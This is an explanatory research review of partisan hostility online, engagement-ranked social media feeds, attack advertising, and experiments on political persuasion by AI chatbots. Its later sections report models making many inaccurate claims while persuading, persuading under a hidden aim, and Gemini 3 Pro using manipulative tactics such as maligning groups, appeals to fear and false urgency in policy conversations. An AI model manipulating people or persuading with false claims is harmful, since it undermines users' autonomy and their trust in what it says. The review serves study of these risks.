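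A reasonable estimate is that between a quarter and a third of American partisans will hurt an individual opposing voter when it costs them nothing, at least during an election season. In Gershon and Fridman's study, 27.5 percent of participants preferred taking a dollar from the opposing side to giving one to their own, which falls in the same range, although the targets were organisations. The share who would pay to hurt an opposing voter must be smaller, since anyone willing to pay for harm should also accept it for free. How much smaller is unknown, and measuring it would require an experiment that charges participants a rising price to take money from an individual opponent and counts how many are still willing at each step. The 12-cent experiment came closest because it included one costly choice, but its headline rates combine that choice with the two free ones.

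## Does hostility toward the other party spread further online, and does seeing it change people?

In the United States, posts about the other party spread further than posts about one's own, and seeing a lot of hostile political content makes people feel slightly colder toward the other party. Researchers have much less evidence that this content changes votes. A post can spread without changing the people who share it, or make readers more hostile without changing how they vote.

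### How a feed can favour hostility by accident

Users of X write about 400 million posts a day and each user reads only a few hundred, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*, so software has to choose which posts to show. The company earns money from advertising and wants people to keep scrolling, but that goal is too broad to determine which post someone should see next, so engineers instead use reactions they can predict for a single post. In April 2023, Twitter (renamed X that July) predicted ten kinds of engagement for each tweet, including whether the user would reply to it, retweet it or linger on it for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*).

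In simplified form, the system gives each kind of reaction a weight and adds up the predictions:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(repost) + …

P is the estimated chance that this user will react to this post in that way. Posts with higher scores appear nearer the top. X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*).

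Suppose a platform ranks posts by a score that counts only likes, worth 1 each, and replies, worth 27 each. A post about a reopened library has a 6 percent chance of a like and a 0.2 percent chance of a reply, so it scores 0.06 + 27 × 0.002, or about 0.11. A post calling the other party's voters parasites has only a 3 percent chance of a like but a 1 percent chance of a reply, so it scores 0.30. The insult ranks higher even though half as many people would like it. This can happen without a term for hostility in the formula and without anyone at the company wanting more of it. The same arithmetic would apply to a language model that a developer tunes on audience reactions.

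A furious reply raises a post's score as much as a grateful one. Epstein and colleagues asked 715 American users of X about their values in autumn 2024 and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts from their feeds. People mostly followed accounts whose posts fitted their own values (an average correlation of 0.30), but among those posts, the algorithm tended to promote ones that conflicted with the users' values (−0.15). Likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well, but replies hardly did, and Democrats replied slightly more to posts that clashed with their values. Arguing with a post may therefore lead the algorithm to show a user more posts like it.

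Epstein and colleagues say this loop is possible but still needs a causal test. They recorded only 961 likes, reposts and replies by participants themselves, and under 7 percent of all reactions were replies, so the pattern for replies may depend on a few dozen of them. A clash of values also differs from hostility, since a post praising tradition can irritate a reader without insulting anyone.

The psychologist William Brady and several colleagues reported in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021) that people whose outrage earned likes and shares later expressed more of it. If so, a ranking system that favours angry posts would eventually have more of them to show.

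### What people share

All of this depends on hostile posts getting more reactions. In *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021) analysed 2.7 million Facebook posts and tweets from American news outlets and members of Congress, mostly from the years before the 2020 election. They counted the words in each post that referred to either political side, such as politicians' names and labels like "leftist" or "far-right". They also counted emotional words and adjusted for factors such as the account's number of followers and whether the post included a picture or link.

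| Each additional word | Change in shares |
|---|---|
| About the other side | +67% |
| Expressing negative emotion | +14% |
| Both moral and emotional | +10% |
| About one's own side | +5% (could be zero) |
| Expressing positive emotion | −5% |

These percentages multiply, so the model predicts about 2.8 times as many shares for a post with two words about the other side as for a similar post with none. The effect was larger for members of Congress (99 percent per word) than for news outlets (41 percent), and it did not differ reliably between left and right or between Facebook and Twitter. Posts that mentioned only the other side were shared more than twice as often as posts that mentioned only their own.

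The main weakness of the study by Rathje and colleagues is that it counted mentions of opponents, which may not be hostile. One of the most shared posts in their data, with more than 80,000 shares, was a liberal outlet's announcement that President Trump had been impeached. It counted as a post about the other side because it contained the word "Trump", but people had other reasons to share it. Trump alone can't explain the result, since general labels such as "liberal" and "conservative" had an even larger effect than politicians' names. Each word about the other side was also associated with roughly twice as many "angry" reactions on Facebook, which suggests that many of the posts did stir up ill feeling. Still, outlets may write about opponents most when something dramatic has happened, and people share dramatic news regardless of whom it concerns.

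The advantage of attacking opponents can also disappear temporarily. *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises* examined posts from partisan accounts around two events in July 2024, the attempted assassination of Trump and Joe Biden's withdrawal from the presidential race. Hostility toward the other side ordinarily predicted engagement best for both parties, but right after the threat to their own leader, expressions of solidarity became significantly more predictive. The study extends earlier findings from more violent crises, including Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. *Social identity correlates of social media engagement* examined the six months before and after that invasion began. A system optimized for engagement would presumably favor expressions of solidarity in the weeks after such a crisis, then return to hostility.

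### Does moral language spread by itself?

Brady is best known for a 2017 finding that he and his colleagues called moral contagion. In tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change, each word that was both moral and emotional was associated with about 20 percent more retweets. The claim became influential partly because it seemed to mean that writers could reach more people by adding words like "kill", "protest" or "compassion".

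Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, reproduced the result with the original data, then tried the method on six other sets of tweets about subjects from Brexit to COVID-19. Without controls for other factors, moral-emotional words predicted wider spread in only two of the six. In the two sets where they could add the original controls, the effect held for tweets about the Mueller investigation but disappeared for tweets about COVID-19.

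Burton and colleagues then tested a deliberately absurd theory, that tweets spread because they contain the letters X, Y and Z. Those letters predicted more sharing in four of the six datasets. In five of the six, counting them predicted the spread of tweets better than counting moral-emotional words did. They argue that in huge and messy data, almost anything can correlate with popularity, and that researchers can make an effect appear or disappear through defensible choices about outliers and controls.

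In response, Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025) ran a large replication with an analysis plan fixed in advance and combined it with the other available studies in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*. Each moral-emotional word was associated with 12 percent more sharing on average, and 15 percent in the replication alone. The effect seems real, though smaller than Brady first reported. Averaging more correlations doesn't fully answer Burton and colleagues, however, because the same hidden causes could affect all the correlations. Experiments help more with this problem. Brady and Van Bavel ran five, with 2,498 participants in total, and found that adding moral-emotional expressions to political messages made people more willing to share them. The participants only stated an intention to share, but the wording must have caused the difference.

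The effect also depends on the subject. On Chinese social media, according to *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events*, posts with moral-emotional wording spread widely when people blamed individuals for a problem. When the topic was how institutions govern, such wording did less to help posts spread and sometimes reduced their reach. This loosely fits the American pattern, since a post about the other party also gives readers someone to blame.

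Burton and colleagues' warning also applies to the 67 percent figure, which comes from counting words in existing posts, not from a randomized experiment. That effect is much larger than those found for the letters X, Y and Z (at most 13 percent per letter), so it is harder to dismiss as noise, but it could still be a side effect of newsworthiness.

### What the algorithm adds

People might see hostile posts because they follow hostile accounts or because the ranking algorithm promotes those posts. To separate the two causes, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 and collected two lists of tweets for each: the ten that the algorithm would have shown first, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. The users then rated the tweets from both lists in a mixed order.

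The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger than those in chronological timelines, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility between the political sides, by 0.24. One standard deviation is the typical variation between users' chronological timelines, so the algorithm raised hostility by about a quarter of that variation. Among political tweets alone, anger rose by 0.75. Users also said the algorithm's tweets made them feel worse about their political opponents (by 0.17) and slightly better about their own side (by 0.08). The results were similar when GPT-4, rather than users, rated the tweets' content.

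Overall, users liked the algorithm's selection of tweets very slightly more than the chronological one, but they liked its selection of political tweets less, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's own tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform, so it was holding their attention partly with political posts that they said they would rather not see.

Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline from the tweets that each user had said they wanted. It contained less hostility, but almost all of the reduction came from removing attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as in the engagement algorithm's timeline. People apparently object more to insults aimed at them than to insults in general, so a company could give users what they say they want and still show them plenty of contempt for their opponents. But the researchers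 had only about twenty tweets per user to choose from, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm. Users might have chosen differently if more civil posts from the other side had been available. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets by choosing the less hostile one, they sharply reduced hostility without showing people more posts from their own side.

The study took a snapshot of each timeline and measured readers' feelings immediately after each tweet. Someone who has just read an insult and is then asked about "people or groups on the Left" is likely to report a reaction, but that reaction may fade within hours.

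### Reranking the feed on X

To find out whether hostile posts change people for longer than that, researchers have to control who sees them. Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, started with a prepared feed of political posts. They took eight attitudes from political science that indicate unwillingness to take part in democracy in good faith:

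- partisan animosity
- approval of undemocratic methods
- approval of violence against the other side
- willingness to back candidates who break democratic rules
- rejection of cooperation between the parties
- distrust of other people
- a wish to keep away from the other party's supporters
- judging disputed facts by which side they help

In an experiment with 1,380 American partisans, human raters scored posts and the researchers moved the worst ones down the feed. Participants who saw that version reported a quarter of a standard deviation less partisan animosity than those who saw an engagement-based feed. The researchers then used GPT-4 to score the posts. Its ratings agreed well with the human ones (a correlation of 0.75), and repeating the experiment with 558 new participants gave the same result.

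The language model could score posts fast enough to test the idea on people's own feeds. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) ran this test in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, which Science published in November 2025 under a new title. They didn't need X's cooperation, because participants installed a browser extension that intercepted the "For You" feed as it loaded and sent it to the researchers' server. Software on the server picked out the political posts, and a language model gave each post a point for each of the eight attitudes it expressed. Posts with four or more points counted as antidemocratic or hostile. The server then sent back a reordered feed, with a delay of about three seconds when the participant first opened it.

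The researchers ran two parallel experiments, each with its own control group. In one, they moved high-scoring posts so far down the feed that participants would see them only after a lot of scrolling. In the other, they added high-scoring posts that matched the participant's own politics, taken from other participants' feeds. The changes began after three days of unaltered feeds and lasted a week in the summer of 2024, during the presidential campaign. The 1,256 people who finished were all American Democrats or Republicans who used X on a computer and saw at least some political content there. Two thirds were Democrats. High-scoring posts already made up about a tenth of everything participants saw.

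| | Fewer high-scoring posts | More high-scoring posts |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure, compared with control | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth toward the other party, asked in the feed | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Warmth toward the other party, the day after | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Anger, asked in the feed | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, asked in the feed | −3.7 | +4.4 |

Participants rated their feelings on scales from 0 to 100. The effect on warmth lasted until the final survey and was about the same for Democrats and Republicans. The effects on anger and sadness had disappeared by then. Nearly three quarters of participants noticed no effect of the extension, so they probably weren't giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

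This is the best evidence that seeing such posts makes people colder toward the other party, because people were assigned at random to see more or fewer of them, and adding them made people colder while removing them made people warmer. The change from a week of altered feeds was small, at two degrees, or roughly an eighth of the 17 degrees by which Americans' average rating of the opposing party fell over several decades. The estimates are also imprecise, and the true gain in warmth the day after could plausibly be between almost nothing and four degrees. This imprecision may be why adding 23 percent more of these posts seemed to matter as much as removing nearly all of them, though a few additional posts may instead do a lot of damage.

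We can't tell from the experiment how much of the effect came from plain hostility. The posts that were moved combined several attitudes, perhaps contempt with a refusal to compromise and a call to ignore the courts. A post that only insulted the other party might have scored one or two points and stayed in place. In an exploratory analysis, people who saw more partisan animosity felt colder toward the other party afterward, but so did people who saw more opposition to bipartisanship or more biased treatment of facts.

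Giving the other party a lower thermometer rating is also much milder than spite. Having participants play the nastiness game at the end of a reranking experiment would show whether they had become more willing to hurt an opponent.

Reranking had no significant effect on time spent on X, likes or reposts. People who saw more high-scoring posts reposted about twice as often as their control group (1.07 percent of posts against 0.52), but the difference could have been due to chance. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, yet high-scoring political posts did no better than moderate ones, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that hostility makes posts spread. Perhaps much of the advantage that Rathje and colleagues found comes from political conflict as a subject, regardless of tone.

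### Longer experiments

A week is a short test, and X may differ from other platforms. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative ranking systems on 9,386 American users of Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. Taken together, the new systems narrowed the gap between people's ratings of their own party and of the other by 1.5 degrees. Part of this change came from people rating their own party lower, so their ratings of the other party rose by less than 1.5 degrees.

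Two of the five systems had a clear effect on their own. One ranked constructive posts higher and insults, threats and moral outrage lower. The other left hostile posts alone and added news from a range of reliable outlets. A system that only raised constructive posts had no clear effect, which suggests that reducing hostility matters, but the difference between it and the system that also lowered hostile posts was too small to be sure. Stray and colleagues found no significant change in empathy for the other side or in support for partisan violence. People spent about 20 seconds less a day on Facebook and about 20 seconds more on X, so X's existing ranking may not have been the best one for keeping them there.

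Both experiments probably understate the effect of a platform changing its ranking for everyone, since the people who wrote the posts had no reason to write differently. Stray and colleagues also could not alter participants' phone feeds. Even so, six months of treatment did not produce a larger effect than one week. The treatments differed too much for a strict comparison, but nothing here suggests that small daily exposures add up to hatred over time.

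Earlier experiments, run with Meta's cooperation during the 2020 election, found no effect on users' feelings about the parties. Researchers gave Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, removed reshared posts, or showed them less from like-minded sources. These results are compatible with those of Piccardi and colleagues because none of the changes singled out hostile content, which can still fill a chronological feed.

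### Beliefs and votes

Feeds can change political opinions without making people more hostile. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid 4,965 American users in summer 2023 to spend about seven weeks on either X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one, assigned at random. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic one became more conservative on several questions. For example, 25 percent of them called the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Their feelings toward the two parties and their party identification did not measurably change.

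The algorithm showed people more conservative posts and more posts from political activists, and it cut posts from news organisations by more than half. Users began following some of the conservative activists it showed them. That probably explains why people who switched the algorithm off did not move back, since they kept seeing the accounts they already followed. The same explanation may apply to the chronological-feed experiment at Meta, which tested only what happens when people leave an algorithm they have used for years.

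Only about a quarter of users had chosen the chronological feed themselves, and they may be easier or harder to influence than everyone else. The change in opinion also seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents. But the result makes it risky to infer one outcome from another. In Milli and colleagues' study, the algorithm's tweets made users feel worse about their opponents as they read them. Gauthier and colleagues detected no such effect in their survey after seven weeks of the algorithm, although opinions on policy did change.

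None of these feed experiments shows that a hostile post changed anyone's vote. Gauthier and colleagues mention one study that came closer, in which people stopped using Facebook during the 2020 election. Their reported votes shifted slightly away from Trump, but the change did not meet the threshold the researchers had set in advance. Those people also gave up everything else on Facebook, so even a clear result would not have shown that hostile posts were responsible.

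## Do hostile appeals persuade people better than facts or positive appeals?

Hostile appeals don't seem to change more minds than facts or positive appeals. On average, candidates gain no votes by attacking their opponents, and in most experiments chatbots change the most opinions when they make many factual claims. Hostility may be better at getting people to act on views they already hold, but none of the large experiments with AI has tested an appeal to partisan spite.

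### Attack advertising

Many campaign professionals are sure that attacks work. A former leader of the New Mexico State Senate said you could watch an opponent's poll numbers fall while a negative ad ran. In the 2006 congressional elections, more than four fifths of the ads from both parties' campaign committees were negative. Lau, Sigelman and Rovner, in *The Effects of Negative Political Campaigns* (2007), cite both examples and then test the belief on 111 studies of real and invented campaigns. They converted every finding to a common scale:

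d = (average outcome with attacks − average outcome without them) / standard deviation

A d of 0.2 means that attacks shifted the outcome by a fifth of a standard deviation.

| Effect of attacks on | Findings | Average d |
|---|---|---|
| How well people remember the ad | 21 | +0.35 |
| Dislike of the candidate under attack | 31 | +0.14 |
| Liking for the attacker | 40 | −0.21 |
| Intention to vote for the attacker | 27 | −0.02 |
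| Actual votes for the attacker | 16 | −0.04 |
| Actual turnout | 36 | +0.03 |

The New Mexico politician may well have seen what he described, because attacks make people like the target a little less. But they also make people like the attacker less, and the net effect on votes is close to zero. Only ten studies directly compared feelings toward the two candidates, and their results varied too much to show which one attacks usually hurt more. Small studies had the most dramatic results, so the effects on liking looked more than twice as big before Lau and colleagues gave larger studies more weight.

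Later research seems to support this. According to *What the research shows*, the Polarization Research Lab's summary for general readers, attacks hurt the target only at certain times and among small groups of voters, and the effect on votes mostly fades.

These results don't settle whether spite persuades, because a negative campaign can be fair. Lau and colleagues generally accepted each study's own definition of negativity, so an ad criticizing a senator's voting record could count alongside one that called him a traitor. Neither ad appeals to spite by promising viewers that his supporters will suffer. The average effect could also still be zero if some kinds of hostility win votes and others lose them.

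The backlash also depends on viewers knowing whom to blame. American candidates for federal office have to appear in their own ads and say they approve the message. If anonymous accounts post AI-written attacks, readers have no candidate to blame. The attacks might hurt the target without hurting the candidate they help, though the research on advertising can't show whether this happens.

### Do attacks bring people out to vote?

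An attack that persuades nobody could still help the attacker if it made their own supporters more likely to vote. Psychologists often describe anger as an emotion that pushes people to act. Attack ads are only an indirect test of this idea, since they can leave viewers bored or disgusted with everyone involved instead of angry.

Lau and colleagues found 57 estimates of the effect of attacks on turnout, which average about zero. They also found weak evidence that attacks raise turnout among partisans and lower it among independents, effects that would partly cancel out in an average. But only nine studies addressed this, and the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Maier, Stier and Dian (2025) still describe the research as inconclusive in *Negative campaigning and electoral mobilization*, a study of German state elections. Some studies find that attacks raise turnout,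 some find that they lower it, and others find no effect. Most of the studies are American.

Attacks can discourage people as well as anger them. Lau and colleagues found small but consistent declines in trust in government and in people's sense that they can influence politics. Someone who is furious with the other party but believes voting changes nothing may stay home.

### Chatbots that argue with facts

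Experiments with chatbots can isolate the effect of an appeal better than studies of real campaigns, because researchers can tell the same model to argue in different ways. Kobi Hackenburg, a researcher at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, has led or co-led several of the largest. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it for about nine minutes with a model that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again.

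The researchers gave each model one of eight instructions at random. The basic one told it only to be as persuasive as possible. The others told it to

- present a lot of facts and evidence
- tell stories
- draw out the person's views before arguing ("deep canvassing")
- point out that other people agree
- appeal to the person's own moral values
- use techniques from debates in the British Parliament
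- choose freely among all of these

Models told to use facts were the most persuasive, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction to be persuasive. The next best instruction gained only about 1.4 points over the basic one. Appeals to moral values and deep canvassing did worse than the basic instruction.

The number of claims seems to explain much of this. Each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than 10 otherwise.

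A later study supports this explanation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that chatbots moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did. The chatbots made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers made them write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, that number fell to about 12, and the chatbots did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Shorter messages have less room for every kind of argument, so this doesn't prove that the claims made the chatbots more persuasive. But across the experiments, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did.

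The claims did not have to be true to persuade people. In the 2025 study, the facts instruction lowered the share of GPT-4o's claims that were accurate from 78 to 62 percent, and in one experiment it lowered GPT-4.5's from 70 to 56 percent. Falsehood itself did not seem to help, though. When the researchers told a model to make things up, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. Models probably make more errors when they have to produce a lot of evidence quickly. People are poor at noticing false claims. In the contest with human experts, the share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether participants thought their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

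None of the eight instructions called for anger or contempt. The one based on parliamentary debates may have produced some, since members of Parliament do insult each other. The researchers also removed topics that named individual people, so the models had no obvious politician to attack. The study therefore shows that facts persuaded people better than stories, social norms and moral appeals, but it did not test hostile appeals.

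Facts and hostility can also appear in the same message. A chatbot that lists twenty-five harmful things the other party has done is making twenty-five checkable claims. Researchers who only count claims would attribute the chatbot's success to information, even if the list worked by making people angry.

### Chatbots that argue for a candidate

Elections give people more reason for hostility than questions about housing policy. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for one of two leading candidates before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025).

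In the American experiment, conversations shifted people's preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. In a commentary on the research, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) note that the shift is larger than the average political ad achieves. When Lin and colleagues asked how people would vote if the election were held that day, Americans were 2 to 3 percentage points more likely to choose a candidate if their chatbot had argued for that candidate instead of the rival. The difference was 8 to 10 points in Canada and 6 to 9 points in Poland.

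Some of the Canadian and Polish chatbots had to argue without facts or evidence. In Canada, this reduced the gain in votes for the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, from 7.2 points to 2.5. The restriction had no detectable effect on votes for his Liberal rival, Mark Carney, or for either Polish candidate. Facts clearly helped in Poilievre's case, but these vote results are too uneven to show that persuasion always depends on them.

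Lin and colleagues told the American and Canadian chatbots to be "positive, respectful, and fact-based", so they did not test hostile appeals. They later used two language models to look for 27 persuasion strategies in the conversations, including stirring up anger, calling the opponent names and dwelling on the opponent's faults. Vargiu and Nai report that factual information was one of the strongest predictors of success, while emotional appeals were less common and less persuasive.

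That is only weak evidence against anger's effectiveness. A chatbot that is trying to be respectful will rarely stir up anger, and probably only mildly when it does. It may also resort to anger with people who have already rejected its other arguments, which would make anger look less effective than it is.

### What models do when told only to persuade

If hostility were an obviously good tactic, a model might use it without being told to. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) provide some evidence on this in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. They tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in two American experiments with 19,145 participants in total. They told some models to use information and told others only to persuade.

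The chatbots did better than real campaign advertisements. They raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 20 percentage points, compared with 14 for a video ad. They lowered support for a $15 minimum wage by about 14 points, compared with an estimated 6 for an ad. The second comparison is weaker because the ad failed to load, so the researchers used an estimate from an earlier study. The chatbots also had the advantage of length, since a typical conversation included more than 600 words from the chatbot, while the videos lasted a minute at most.

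Overall, the instruction to use information did not make the models more persuasive. It seemed to help Claude Sonnet 4.5 a little, but GPT-5's effect fell from 20 points to 11. Chen and colleagues suggest that the benefit of such instructions depends on the model. They also note that forbidding a chatbot to use facts, as Lin and colleagues did, may make it argue worse in general.

To find out what the models were doing, the researchers had a language model compare batches of conversations and suggest what might explain the differences in persuasion. This produced ten strategies:

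- asking about the person's situation
- responding to what the person had said
- offering compromises
- validating concerns
- suggesting actions
- treating the discussion as joint problem-solving
- rebutting the person
- admitting trade-offs
- citing evidence
- appealing to moral values

None of them involves hostility to a party, which suggests the models did not depend on it. However, the analysis was based on differences between models and between instructions, so it could have missed a tactic that every model used to the same extent under every instruction. The topics were also policies rather than candidates or parties.

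Another language model then rated how much each strategy was used in 4,790 conversations, on a scale from 1 to 5. Each extra point for suggesting actions, such as calling a state representative, was associated with 0.38 points more opinion change on a five-point scale. Each extra point for rebutting the person was associated with 0.33 points less. Citing sources and numbers had almost no association with opinion change.

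Chen and colleagues warn against treating these correlations as causal. A chatbot is more likely to suggest calling a representative to someone who is already being persuaded, and more likely to argue with someone who isn't. Even if rebuttals backfire, that would be weak evidence about spite, because arguing with a person is different from joining her in contempt for somebody else, which may build rapport.

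### Getting people to sign

The studies so far mostly measured people's stated beliefs or voting intentions, but *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured their actions. The researchers ran two experiments with 14,779 British adults, in September 2025 and March 2026. Each participant rated a petition and the organisation behind it, then talked with a model for about seven minutes. The researchers instructed the model to persuade the participant to sign without revealing this aim. A control group talked with a model about a neutral topic, such as recycling.

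The petitions were real and called for measures such as protecting trees, ending child poverty, restricting facial recognition and allocating seats in Parliament in proportion to votes. Participants counted as signing only if they entered their name and email address on a separate page and agreed to receive updates from the organisation.

The conversations raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and by 19.7 points in the second, which tested strategies designed to produce action. People also donated about 8 pence more of their bonus in the first experiment, and in the second they were 6.1 points more likely to direct a small charity payment to the petition's sponsor.

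The second experiment compared eight strategies, with about 1,000 people in each:

| Strategy | What the model tried to do | Rise in signing (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Combined | Choose freely among all the others | 23.7 |
| Planning | Get the person to decide when, where and how to sign | 21.2 |
| Commitment | Lead the person from shared values to a firm pledge | 20.6 |
| Emotional activation | Arouse empathy and moral outrage | 16.2 to 20.6 |
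| Identity | Describe the person as someone who acts on their values | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Regret | Have the person imagine regretting not signing | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Impact | Show what one person's action can achieve | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Information | Give facts and evidence about the issue | 16.2 |

Four strategies fell between commitment and information. Emotional activation is the closest any of these experiments came to hostility. The model had instructions to use vivid images, the point of view of those affected and the injustice of their situation. This approach drew on earlier research into how moral emotions predict support for political action. It clearly worked better than no persuasion, but it beat plain information by at most 4.4 points and did worse than helping people make a plan. With groups of this size, chance alone can produce gaps of two or three points, so the order of the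 four middle strategies means little.

Information, which had done best at changing opinions in 2025, was again among the best strategies for changing opinions but came last at getting signatures. The strategies that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the two effects were only weakly correlated (0.05 across 15 conditions in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second). Conditions in which people felt they had learned more also tended to change opinions more (a correlation of about 0.86 in both experiments), but feeling that they had learned something did not predict whether people signed.

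Those low correlations are not conclusive, because with only eight strategies they are compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. Better evidence comes from the first experiment, where information raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions, but produced about the same number of signatures as they did.

Information can still move people to act if it is about the action. In the contest between AI and human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues had a chatbot raise money for Save the Children by explaining what individual donations achieve. People who talked to the chatbot gave 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than the control group, while those who talked to professional canvassers gave 7 pence more than the control group. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years.

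### Would spite mobilize more people than it converts?

In the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the cause, while signing rose mainly among people who did. The analysis was exploratory and needs repeating, but the researchers checked that the pattern did not arise simply because supporters' ratings had no room left to rise.

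A small model helps explain how this can happen. Suppose a person signs when

s + a + p > t

Here s is her support for the cause before the conversation, a is the change in her support, p is any further push to act, and t is the total needed for her to fill in the form. Suppose a supporter has s = 6, an opponent has s = 2, and t is 7 for both. A conversation full of new facts might add 3 points to the opponent's support but only half a point to the supporter's, because she has heard most of it before. The opponent ends up at 5 and the supporter at 6.5, so neither signs. A conversation about when and how to sign might change nobody's opinion but add a push of 1.5 to both. The supporter then reaches 7.5 and signs, while the opponent reaches only 3.5 and does not.

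This matters for spite because a hostile appeal probably works more like a push than like new information. Suppose a chatbot tells a voter that signing a petition will humiliate the other party. If β is again the weight she puts on the other side's welfare and h is the harm she expects, the push is −βh, which is positive only if she bears the other side ill will. The appeal will often push hardest on partisans who already support the cause. An independent may feel nothing, or may think less of the cause for attracting such people. Spite should therefore mobilize more people than it converts.

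The inference is reasonable, but the support for it is mostly indirect. Research on attack advertising hinted that it brings out partisans and puts off independents, which fits well, but this was never a firm result. In the American experiment by Lin and colleagues, chatbots raised the stated chance of voting among their own candidate's supporters by about 2.5 points on a 100-point scale, but failed to talk the other candidate's supporters out of voting. That pattern fits too, but it came from chatbots instructed to be positive and respectful. Since friendly appeals can mobilize supporters, a hostile appeal that did the same would not be evidence that hostility is especially effective. In Canada, the chatbots did not significantly raise turnout intentions among supporters overall, and in Poland they did so for only one of the two candidates.

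Emotional activation provides a slightly more direct test. If outrage were unusually effective, that strategy should have stood out, and it did not. However, its instructions combined outrage with empathy, and the outrage was mostly on behalf of victims. Being angry about how farmers treat mother pigs is different from wanting Conservative voters to suffer. The participants were also British, and the petitions did not ask them to take a party's side.

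Mobilization has a practical advantage, whatever the appeal, because an action can still count after the appeal's effect fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after their conversations, the chatbots' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the fundraising experiment, they found no detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. But the charity still had the money people had already given, and a vote counts even if the voter loses interest the next day. If a campaign used spite just before an election, the feeling would only need to last until people voted.

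None of these experiments isolated the effect of hostility to the out-party. Doing so would require comparing two chatbots that make the same factual claims and the same request, but only one adds that the other party's supporters deserve to lose. Researchers would also have to record how participants felt about that party beforehand, and count both the people already on the chatbot's side who acted and the opponents or independents who changed their minds.

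## How often do AI models malign opponents, and does it work?

Google's Gemini 3 Pro used a manipulative tactic in almost a third of its replies about public policy when researchers told it to manipulate people, and in about one in eleven when they gave it only a position to argue for. Disparaging a group of people was one of its three most common tactics. People whose conversations included such disparagement were more likely to change their minds, but this correlation doesn't show that the disparagement persuaded anyone.

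*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments that Google DeepMind ran with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. The experiments covered investments, food supplements and public policy, with 3,603 people in the policy experiments. They recorded how often the model maligned people, unlike the persuasion experiments that tested facts against stories or moral appeals.

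### Three conditions

The researchers gave each participant in the policy experiments one of three issues from their own country. Americans, for example, might discuss whether to end federal funding for public broadcasters, while British participants might discuss tax breaks for private schools. Participants rated their support from 0 to 100, and then the researchers put them into one of three conditions at random:

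- **Told to manipulate.** The model had a hidden goal, to make the person support or oppose the policy, and instructions to use specific manipulative cues.
- **Given only a goal.** The model had a hidden goal but no instructions about cues. The researchers told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the person.
- **Cards.** Participants turned over six cards with ready-made arguments for one side and never talked to the model.

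Conversations with the model lasted at least five exchanges. Participants then rated the policy again and could sign a petition and give some of a $3 bonus (or its local equivalent) to a campaigning non-profit. The researchers had invented the non-profits and told participants so at the end.

The cards were also one-sided, so comparing them with the model shows what a conversation adds to reading a few arguments. The comparison between the two groups who talked to the model is more relevant to spite, because it shows what the instruction to manipulate adds.

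### Eight cues and an automated judge

Akbulut and colleagues looked for eight cues, which they chose with the help of outside experts:

- appealing to guilt
- appealing to fear, by exaggerating real dangers or making up new ones
- othering and maligning
- casting doubt on the person's sources of information, such as friends or the news media
- casting doubt on the person's own memory or judgement
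- making false promises
- pressing the person to conform to what others do
- creating false urgency or scarcity
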